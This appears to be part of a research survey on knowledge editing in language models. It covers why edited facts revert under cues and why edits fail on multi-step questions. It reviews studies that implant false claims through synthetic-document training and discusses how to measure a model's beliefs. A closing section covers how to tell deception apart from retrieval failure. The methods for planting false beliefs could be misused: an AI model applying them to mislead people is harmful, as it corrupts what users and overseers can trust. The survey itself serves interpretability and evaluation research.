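Even if an edit leaves neighbouring facts intact, the fact it replaced may stay in the weights, and the model may return to it when a question favours it. This would be proactive interference. In an example from *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (Xie, Cao and colleagues, 2025), an edit changed the US president from Joe Biden to Donald Trump in Llama-3-8B. The edited model completed "The President of the United States is" with Trump's name, but went back to Biden when the question "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" preceded the prompt.

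### Cues that favour the old answer

Xie and colleagues call such edits superficial. They placed one of three texts before the prompt: a short Wikipedia summary of the old answer, the old answer repeated several times, or a question linking the old answer to the subject. The table shows the percentage of CounterFact test cases in which the old answer came back. Without the added text, the new answer was more probable than the old one in at least 98% of cases.

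| Model | Editor | Summary | Repetition | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | ROME | 55 | 62 | 38 |
| Llama-3-8B | MEMIT | 53 | 40 | 37 |
| Llama-3-8B | AlphaEdit | 73 | 68 | 35 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ROME | 56 | 53 | 64 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MEMIT | 35 | 31 | 37 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | AlphaEdit | 54 | 48 | 41 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | ROME | 60 | 49 | 68 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | MEMIT | 74 | 79 | 66 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | AlphaEdit | 73 | 68 | 55 |

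The researchers limited the test set to cases in which the old answer had already returned after an edit by ROME, MEMIT or a third method, MEND, so these rates do not measure what share of all edits is superficial.

All three texts also contain the old answer, and the model may partly be copying it, much as models return an outdated preference that a dialogue has just repeated. Repeating a third name instead, such as Mitt Romney, would show how much of the effect is copying. If the model then answered Romney far less often than it answers Biden, the stored fact must also contribute.

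### What carries the old answer

Xie and colleagues looked for the source of the old answer by running the edited models with and without the added text, then copying single hidden states from the first run into the second. Copying early-layer states at the last token of the subject's name made the new answer less probable, but the old answer gained little and still ranked behind it. Copying late-layer states at the last position made the old answer more probable than the new one. The added text therefore seems to weaken the new fact in the early layers, while attention in the late layers seems to bring in the old one.

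The researchers then switched off the late attention heads that promoted the old answer most. Across three models and two editing methods, the old answer's average probability fell from 55–58% to 32–40%. The new answer's rose from 12–16% to 18–26% but remained lower in every case.

ROME's formula suggests why a change of context can weaken an edit. Suppose the surrounding text changes the query from the subject's key $k_e$ to $q$, and the original matrix $W$ gives the same old output for both. If $p$ is the whitened overlap between $k_e$ and $q$, and $v_e$ is the output that the edit writes, the edited matrix returns a mixture:

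$$\hat{W}q = (1 - p)\,Wk_e + p\,v_e$$

At $p = 1$ only the new fact remains, but at $p = 0.4$ the old fact makes up 60% of the mixture. Original training may have linked the old answer to many different queries, whereas ROME uses one key averaged over a few contexts.

Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, measured this weakening. Without changing the edited model's weights, they trained a prefix of 16 vectors to bring back the old answers to 1,000 edited questions, then tested it on 1,000 others. Averaged over three models and five editors, the prefix restored the original model's top prediction for 80% of the test questions. A version made of ordinary text tokens restored 49%. In models edited with MEMIT, the 16-vector prefix shrank the edit's contribution at the edited layers by 64 to 87%. However, the contribution shrank about as much for facts that did not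 return, so weakening the edit is not enough to bring the old answer back.

The prefix was not trained on the test facts, so it could not have contained their answers. But it also raised the share of right answers in unedited models from 36% to 55%, so its effect is not specific to edits. It may help models retrieve stored facts in general, or it may lead them to answer with a short, plausible name.

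Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, found similar results by changing the weights. For each model and editing method, they trained one mask that set a fixed 4.5 to 15% of an edited layer's weights to zero. On edits not used in training, the mask made the old answer more probable than the new one in 68 to 82% of cases. A mask shared by all these facts cannot store their answers, so the remaining weights must have held them. The edits had produced an unusually strong signal that late attention layers responded to, and the mask removed that response. With the mask in place during editing, ROME's success rate fell from 98% to 38%.

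Holmov and colleagues conclude that ROME and MEMIT suppress old facts without overwriting them. In the terms used for human memory, the old fact remains available but becomes less accessible. *EngramEdit* (2026) reports a comparable reversal in a model that stores edits as updates to a separate lookup memory. When a fact's updates were switched off, 5,228 of the 5,850 prompts that had succeeded now failed, and on average the model favoured the original answers again.

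### When one change should cause others

A new fact often implies further changes. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) calls these ripple effects and gives the example of the footballer Lionel Messi's move from Paris Saint-Germain to Inter Miami. The table applies the paper's tests to this move. The first row gives the lowest score for any model and method. The other rows give ROME's average accuracy on each type of question across many edits to GPT-2 XL.

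| Question after the edit | What should happen | Accuracy on such questions |
|---|---|---|
| Which team does Leo Messi play for? | Changes to Inter Miami | At least 87% |
| Which league does Messi's team play in? | Changes from Ligue 1 to Major League Soccer | 38% |
| Which country does Messi live in? | Probably changes from France to the United States | 27% |
| Which team does Antonela Roccuzzo's husband play for? | Changes to Inter Miami | 38% |
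| Who is Messi's mother? | Stays the same | 38% |

The edit still holds when a question uses another form of the subject's name, but it often fails to change facts that follow from the edited one. Cohen and colleagues used only questions whose underlying facts the model had recalled before the edit, so the last row shows damage to facts that should have stayed the same.

In samples of 200 ripple failures after ROME edits to GPT-2, GPT-NeoX and LLaMA, the models gave the original answer in 20 to 27% of cases, and this was not the most common mistake. In the rest, they declined to answer or produced something else. Proactive interference could explain why old answers return, but most ripple failures need another explanation.

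Edited models have trouble with questions that require the edited fact as one of several steps. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) reports that GPT-2 XL edited with ROME answered 61.5% of single-step questions correctly but only 12.5% of multi-step ones. An editing method that also changes the connections used in reasoning did better on both types of question and reduced the gap to about 25 percentage points.

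Part of the gap exists because combining facts is difficult. *Benchmarking Safety Risks of Knowledge-Intensive Reasoning under Malicious Knowledge Editing* (2026) finds that multi-step accuracy also lags when the prompt supplies the new fact and the weights stay unchanged. A fair test of an edit would therefore compare the edited model's accuracy on questions about the edited fact with the original model's accuracy on equally difficult questions about unedited facts.

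### Competition or another route?

An old fact could return after an edit for two reasons. It may compete with the new fact at retrieval and be retrieved instead, or the edit may have changed one route to the answer while the question uses another that still leads to the old fact.

Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Multi-hop Reasoning through Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Model Editing*, argue that the old fact competes with the new one after an edit. For example, a model edited to change the US president from Obama to Biden may still name Michelle Obama as the president's wife. They measured what remained of the old fact by the score of the old answer ("Obama") on the direct question, relative to the scores of all other tokens. After ROME edits to GPT-J, the model gave more old answers and fewer correct ones on multi-step questions when this relative score was higher.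 Their editing method, KELE, lowers the old answer's score while writing the new fact, and it improved multi-step accuracy in GPT-J and GPT-2 XL.

The correlation also fits the other explanation. A model that strongly associates Obama with the presidency may also have learned directly that Michelle Obama is the president's wife. It could then answer the two-step question without using the edited fact. KELE's improvement is better evidence for competition, unless KELE also wrote the new fact more strongly.

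Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing*, found evidence that GPT-J recalls a fact through different layers in multi-step questions than in direct ones. After an edit that moves Spain's capital from Madrid to Hartford, a model may answer "Hartford" when asked directly but still answer "Madrid" when asked for the capital of the country where Pablo Picasso holds citizenship. Direct questions rely mainly on earlier MLPs at the subject's name, where ROME and MEMIT make their changes. In multi-step questions to the unedited model, information about the unnamed country peaked at the last position in layers 15 to 17, and the answer emerged in layers 21 to 24. Reducing the information about the country in the outputs of MLPs in layers 17 to 21 weakened the answer. Editing the deeper MLPs as well as the earlier ones improved multi-step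 recall.

Writing the same edit redundantly also helps. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that this raised accuracy on two-step questions by at least 15.5 percentage points, nearly doubling it, but made the output somewhat less fluent and the edit somewhat less precise. The paper also reports the opposite error, in which the edited answer appeared where it did not belong, so strengthening a new fact can make it intrude on other answers.

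Suppressing the old answer would help separate the explanations. Suppose the model gives Madrid a probability of 60% and Hartford 5% on the Picasso question. Deleting Madrid from the possible outputs raises Hartford to 12.5% just by rescaling the remaining probabilities. If Madrid was also blocking Hartford inside the model, weakening Madrid's internal support should raise Hartford well above 12.5%. If the second route never led to Hartford, the model should choose another city or say that it does not know. Editing that route should then help even if the old fact stays equally strong elsewhere.

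Xie and colleagues' experiment with attention heads comes close to this test. If switching off the heads had only freed probability for the other answers, the new answer would have risen to about 18 to 25%, close to the 18 to 26% they observed. It rose more than expected in three of the six settings, less in two, and about as expected in one. The result shows no consistent sign of extra blocking, but it does not rule it out, because these estimates use average probabilities and the old answer kept much of its support.

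Suppressing the old fact during the edit does not reliably remove it either. *CoME* (2025) describes an editor that tries to remove the outdated fact while writing the new one, but after these edits, the prefix trained by Baser and colleagues still recovered 77 to 84% of the original predictions. The editor may have left some routes to the old fact unchanged, or the prefix may have weakened the suppression.

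Competition and separate routes may both cause old facts to return after an edit, but the evidence for separate routes is stronger on multi-step questions. Competition is a plausible explanation on direct questions that mention the old answer, once copying is ruled out.

### How firmly models hold implanted facts

Changing many routes at once should produce a more stable edit. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Believe It or Not* by implanting 24 false claims of varying plausibility, mostly in Llama 3.3 70B. One claim was that cakes bake best at 450°F instead of 350°F. They compared persuasive prompts, edits with AlphaEdit, and fine-tuning on a mix of ordinary web text and 40,000 synthetic documents, such as news articles and textbooks.

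Their tests of generality required the model to use the claim without stating it. For the cake claim, the tasks included writing code for a smart oven, describing safety rules for commercial bakeries and estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. Prompting and document training both influenced the model's answers on these tasks, but AlphaEdit largely failed to do so. Training on varied documents generalised better than training on paraphrases of one description, as the route explanation predicts.

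To test robustness, the researchers told the model that its training had included something false, asked it to find errors in a text that assumed the claim, and had another model argue against the claim for four turns. Prompted models often gave up the claim, while models trained on documents usually kept it unless it was wildly implausible. A model trained to accept an inverse cube law of gravity used that law to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to critique a text.

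Thinking for up to about 1,200 tokens barely changed Qwen3-32B's acceptance of the implanted claims. In one response, it mentioned that 350°F is common advice but still chose the implanted 450°F, so the old fact was available but did not determine the answer.

The researchers trained linear probes on internal representations to distinguish ordinary true statements from false ones. The probes tended to classify claims introduced through prompts or document training as true and the original facts as false. In a stricter test on Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers added implanted claims to the probes' training data and tested the probes on claims left out of it. These probes detected most of the false claims, but not the most plausible ones implanted through documents. Detecting a false claim this way does not prove that the model rejects it, because the synthetic documents may have left other traces,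 such as more words that express surprise.

The comparison disadvantages AlphaEdit, which changes single links between subjects and objects. Slocum and colleagues therefore had to split each detailed claim into many short edits, and edits about related subjects can interfere with one another. Document training also gave the model far more text. The results favour document training as a way to implant a detailed belief, but they do not show that it would work better if each method received the same information.

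*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trained models to accept facts supplied in the prompt. The trained models held to these claims more firmly than the original model did when prompted, but the claims withstood repeated challenges less well than those implanted by training on documents.

### Testing an edit against the old fact

A successful edit has to win under cues that favour the old fact. Direct questions and paraphrases mostly test cues close to the one used for editing, so a test set should also include harder ones:

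- Text that mentions the old answer before the question. The same text with an unrelated name shows how much the model is copying.
- A choice between the old and new answers after the model has described the subject. *From Fact Overwriting to Knowledge Evolution* (2026) uses this test because edits that survive direct questions can fail it.
- True-or-false questions about the new fact. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) proposes these because an edit may work through a shortcut that merely produces the new name.
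- Multi-step questions in which the edited subject or the new answer is an intermediate step.
- A learned prefix, when the purpose is to remove private or dangerous information.

Developers should repeat these tests after later edits. In an experiment reported in *Forgetting Is Not a Fix* (2026), researchers erased a fact about the Eiffel Tower from Qwen2-0.5B, then erased two unrelated concepts. The probability of the Eiffel Tower fact rose from about 0.01% to 0.8%, compared with 95% before any erasure. The recovery was small and involved only one fact, but it happened without any attempt to restore that fact.

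The right result also depends on the purpose of the edit. After a correction to a false fact, the model should never give the old answer when asked for the truth, but after an update, it should still give the old answer to questions about the past. For example, a model that has learned of a new president should name the new one for today and the old one for an earlier year, so erasing the old fact completely would create another error.

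## Measuring what a model believes

Tests of the same fact can disagree because each method gives the model different cues and leaves different answers competing with the correct one. Suppose researchers test a model in five ways on the birthplace of Marta Ellingsund, an invented composer who was born in the Norwegian town of Molde but spent her career in Bergen.

| Measure | Result | Conclusion from this measure alone |
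|---|---|---|
| Free recall, 100 samples | Bergen 75, Molde 15, other towns 10 | The model believes she was born in Bergen |
| Multiple choice between Molde, Hamar, Tromsø and Larvik | Molde 88% | It knows she was born in Molde |
| Completion of a biography up to her birthplace | Molde 60% | It has stored Molde, but not firmly |
| Probe on the hidden states | Bergen 0.81, Molde 0.78 | It has no settled belief |
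| Stated confidence, in separate conversations | 85% for Bergen, 40% for Molde | It is fairly sure of Bergen, but its beliefs are incoherent |

A single set of preferences could produce the first three results. The multiple-choice question leaves out Bergen. If its three wrong options together received 2 of the 100 free answers, Molde's share among the four options is 15/17, or 88%. If the biography mentions that she moved to Bergen at nineteen, that rules out Bergen, and Molde's share of the remaining answers is 15/25, or 60%. Both tests raise Molde's share by removing its main competitor, without making Molde any easier to retrieve.

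The probe may score both towns highly because both are strongly associated with her. The stated confidences add up to 125%, although she can't have been born in both. Each question names one town, and naming it may make it seem more likely. Deciding which result to trust requires an account of what a belief is.

### Belief as a pattern in behaviour

On one account, a model believes whatever best predicts what it will say and do across contexts. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) adopts this view for practical reasons. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested how well the view works. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the hidden werewolf in a party game, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. They used 16 prompts for each case, including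 requests for a probability, bets and yes-or-no decisions.

Smolin and Wilder used some of a model's answers to a case to estimate its degree of belief as a single number, then used that number to predict its other answers. For the most capable models, such as GPT-5.6 Terra, the predictions ordered answers correctly 80 to 95% of the time, where 50% is chance. Weaker models were less predictable and often more reluctant to act when the same decision was presented as a bet. In the best models, one stated probability had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined.

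This result favours asking models for their confidence, but the tasks required them to judge evidence in the prompt, not to recall facts. Each task also had only two possible outcomes, whereas a question about someone's birthplace has many competing answers. The beliefs were also not fixed, because when Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reasoned before answering, about half of the variation in their probabilities for the same case depended on which reasoning they happened to write.

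On another account, which *AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, believing a claim means being disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if the claim were true. Since it is unclear what a language model desires, researchers look instead for consistency and inference. *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (Hase, Kozareva and colleagues, 2021) tested both in fine-tuned models with about 100 million weights.

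| Test | Example | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer to two wordings (zsRE questions) | Which team Ali Kanaan plays for, or is associated with | 69.5% |
| Same answer to two wordings (Wikidata5m) | Which award Mary Good received, or won | 25.8% |
| Accepts what follows from a true statement it accepts | A viper is a vertebrate, so it has a brain | 85.6% |
| Rejects a statement after rejecting what follows from it | If a viper has no brain, it is not a vertebrate | 16.5% |

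On zsRE, the models were much more consistent when their first answer was right (92%) than when it was wrong (61%). The 16.5% score is better than it looks. Other figures in the paper imply that the models rejected only about 6% of the original statements, so logically unconnected answers would have scored about 6%. When Hase and colleagues altered the weights to change a single answer, other answers often changed too, for no apparent reason. They concluded that these models had belief-like qualities only to a limited extent.

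Checking consistency across related facts can reveal weaknesses that repeated sampling misses. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected 995 questions that Qwen3-30B answered correctly in all 30 samples. One asked which Brazilian was vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012 (Marcelo Viana). When the researchers added misleading context, such as other speakers agreeing on a different mathematician, accuracy fell to 33.8%.

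Xu and colleagues then scored each fact by combining the share of right answers to the question itself, $p_0$, with the shares for $m$ related questions:

$$S = p_0 \left(\prod_{i=1}^{m} p_i\right)^{1/m}$$

In a further test on Qwen3, misleading context lowered accuracy by 17.6 points on the 35% of facts with the highest scores and by 28.8 points on the 35% with the lowest. The score is strict, since a single related question that the model always gets wrong reduces it to zero. A model that changes its answer to match other speakers may also be deferring to them, as people can do without having weak beliefs.

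*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar pattern in 12 models with 3 to 72 billion weights. It measured a statement's stability, meaning how well its probability held up across a model's other beliefs. Among statements a model considered equally probable, the less stable ones moved more when repeatedly challenged in 83% of the combinations of model and subject area.

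### Belief as a representation the model uses

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, doubt that behaviour alone can reveal a model's beliefs. Economists can pay people for accurate forecasts, but a language model cannot receive the money and may not want it. But researchers can inspect and alter everything inside the model. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look for an internal representation of truth and set four conditions for it, each of which a model can meet to varying degrees.

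- Accuracy. On settled questions that the model should be able to answer, the representation should mostly be right, because true beliefs are supposed to explain the model's success. The difficulty is that other properties coincide with truth on such questions, such as being easy to verify online. The accuracy of one earlier probe fell from over 80% to between 40 and 60% when the test included negated statements.
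- Coherence. Rewording a statement should not change the belief, and the belief in "A and B" should fit the beliefs in A and in B. Coherence alone is too weak, because what most Westerners believe could also form a coherent set.
- Uniformity. The same method of reading the representation should work for cities, numbers and other subjects. Otherwise researchers could not use it on questions whose answers they don't know.
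- Use. The model should rely on the representation when it computes its output. If researchers push the representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood, the model might recommend a newspaper for a walk in the rain.

The probe for Ellingsund's birthplace has so far met none of these conditions. Researchers could test whether the model uses the signal that the probe reads as support for Molde by strengthening that signal and checking whether the model's free-form answers change.

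Later work has applied the conditions selectively. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) studies subjective questions, which have no answer key, so it drops accuracy and relies on coherence and consistency. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) applies the framework to representations of emotion. It finds the strongest evidence for the use condition and does not establish uniformity. Smolin and Wilder's results weaken the claim that behaviour offers too little evidence, at least for capable models, but they do not show what inside the model produces the pattern.

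### Errors that a rewording corrects

Coherence under rewording can help separate errors on facts a model can retrieve from errors on facts it can't. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, asked Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B questions from TriviaQA and SimpleQA. They also asked each question in up to 30 paraphrases, under several instructions and five decoding settings.

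If any of these variants produced the right answer, they called the original error a semantic illusion. The name comes from the finding that people often answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, even though they know the story is about Noah. If every answer was wrong and confident, they called the error a confabulation. If no answer was right but at least one expressed uncertainty, the error went into a third group. The table gives each group's share of the errors when ten paraphrases were used.

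| Instructions | Semantic illusion | Confabulation | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62% | 36% | 2% |
| One more instruction, which invites "I don't know" | 64% | 4% | 32% |

When models were allowed to express uncertainty, most confabulations moved into the third group, while the semantic illusions stayed almost unchanged. The distinction also predicted which errors were easier to fix, even though none of the correction methods used the paraphrases. Seven existing methods based on uncertainty corrected an average of 29.5% of the semantic illusions they flagged but only 3.9% of the confabulations. Using about ten paraphrases gave nearly the same labels as using all 30.

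A semantic illusion need not involve a firmly stored fact. For the median illusion, Gemma answered correctly in only 17% of trials and Llama in 13%. Some illusions may reflect lucky guesses, since a model with a 2% chance of guessing an answer has a 45% chance of guessing it at least once in 30 independent attempts. Kim and colleagues checked that the paraphrases did not make the right answer more probable on average, so hints in the wording are an unlikely explanation for the correct answers, but this check does not rule out luck.

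A confabulation also doesn't prove that the fact is missing. Kim and colleagues treat their rate as an upper limit on inaccessible knowledge, because another paraphrase might still produce the correct answer. A competing answer as strong as Bergen could displace the correct one under every wording, so errors caused by interference may fall into either group.

### Why rewording can leave the average unchanged

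These results can be consistent with those of Calderon and colleagues, who found no significant effect of phrasing, because average accuracy can stay the same while many individual answers change. Suppose a model answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly under one wording, and a second wording corrects 80 of the 400 errors but introduces 80 new ones. Accuracy is 60% under both wordings.

*Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) reports that rewording English multiple-choice questions turned 102 wrong answers right and 149 right answers wrong, though accuracy fell by only 1.9 points.

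The two studies also count success differently. Kim and colleagues start from errors and look for one right answer among many variants, so they can only find improvements. Calderon and colleagues require most of eight samples to be right, so a rise in the share of right answers from 0 to 15% would leave their score unchanged.

Wording sometimes affects average accuracy. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reworded 100 questions from MMLU, a widely used exam-style test, and the mean accuracy of six models fell from 61.5% to 56.4%. The models may have seen the original wording in training, since MMLU is widely available online. Average accuracy is adequate for comparing models on a large test, but finding out what a model believes about Ellingsund requires looking at how its answers to that one question vary.

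### How to test a fact

Researchers should score each fact over several differently worded questions, because extra samples of one question only measure the effect of one cue more precisely. If they use $m$ wordings and take $n$ samples of each, the standard error of the average score is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\tau^2}{m} + \frac{w}{mn}}$$

where $\tau$ is the standard deviation of the true success rate between wordings and $w$ is the average variance of single answers within a wording. With $\tau = 0.3$ and $w = 0.16$, 80 samples of one question give a standard error of 30 percentage points. Eight samples of each of ten questions cost the same and give 10 points. The set should include questions in the reverse direction and questions about what follows from the fact, such as which town's records should contain Ellingsund's birth.

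Recognition tests need strong competitors among the options. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) reports that even small models that recall almost nothing about some relations prefer the right answer to a random alternative at least 50% of the time, and interprets this as knowledge. But guessing between two options would also be right 50% of the time. For Ellingsund, the informative comparison is between Molde and its competitor Bergen. Asking the same question with and without Bergen as an option would also show how much Bergen affects the answer.

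Some trials should leave out the right answer and offer "none of these". If the model confidently picks Hamar when Molde is missing, its choice of Molde in other trials may only mean that Molde was the most plausible name on the list. Models in the vocabulary experiment by Xia and colleagues often made this kind of choice.

Finally, a report should give the distribution of answers under each condition. A score of 15% for the correct answer, Molde, would not show that the model answered Bergen 75% of the time and other towns 10%. Answers that use another name for the right place must count as correct. El Hamdani, Haffoudhi and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Constrained Decoding Reveals Underestimated Parametric Knowledge in Language Models*, restricted models to one accepted form of each name, and the score of Llama-3.1-70B rose from 32.3% to 46.0%. Some of that gain may come from easier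 guessing, because the restriction also excludes wrong answers, so a fair report would give both scores.

### Wrong answers and deception

Deceiving someone means knowingly misleading them, so finding the right answer in a model's weights does not show that its wrong answer was deceptive. If the model tells a biographer that Ellingsund was born in Bergen, it may have failed to retrieve the correct birthplace, Molde, as it does in most trials where it has no reason to mislead anyone.

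A test for deception should ask the same question with and without a reason to mislead. If the model is wrong equally often either way, retrieval failure is the better explanation. If it is wrong more often when given a reason to mislead, the result is still ambiguous, because the added text also changes the retrieval cues. Simhi and colleagues produced errors on known facts merely by introducing the question with a story about a weak student. The comparison therefore needs a control text that is as similar as possible but gives no reason to mislead.

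The evidence would be stronger if the model relied on the right answer in the same conversation. For example, it might order Ellingsund's birth record from Molde for its own task while telling a rival researcher to look in Bergen. Even then, the model could be playing a role. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* warns that context easily changes what models seem to believe, and that models readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to role-play.

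Retrieval interference is an unlikely explanation for a false answer if the model answers correctly under every wording and control text, and goes wrong only when it has a reason to mislead.

### Stored facts that the model does not use

A fact that a probe can read but that affects no output under any prompt is information in the model's weights, not a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein's condition of use supports this distinction.

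However, one wrong answer cannot show that a model never uses a fact. Molde accounts for 15% of the free answers about Ellingsund, and for most answers when Bergen is ruled out. Stalnaker's definition also concerns dispositions, which don't have to affect behavior every time. For example, someone who mistakenly calls a friend Stan still believes that his name is Dan.

It is harder to say how widely a model must use a fact before the fact counts as a belief. Completing a memorised biography is a narrow use, and a model that could do nothing else with Molde would be closer to reciting than to believing. Calderon and colleagues set separate standards for encoding a fact and for knowing it, which shows how far the threshold can move. Stating which cues bring a fact out and whether the model draws conclusions from it is more informative than choosing one threshold for belief.

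Interference can also cause errors on questions about a fact's consequences. When a model is asked where Ellingsund's birth record is, Bergen still competes with Molde. Researchers could weaken the link between Ellingsund and Bergen, then ask again. If the model answers Molde without further training on her birthplace, it already had the fact in a form it could reason with.
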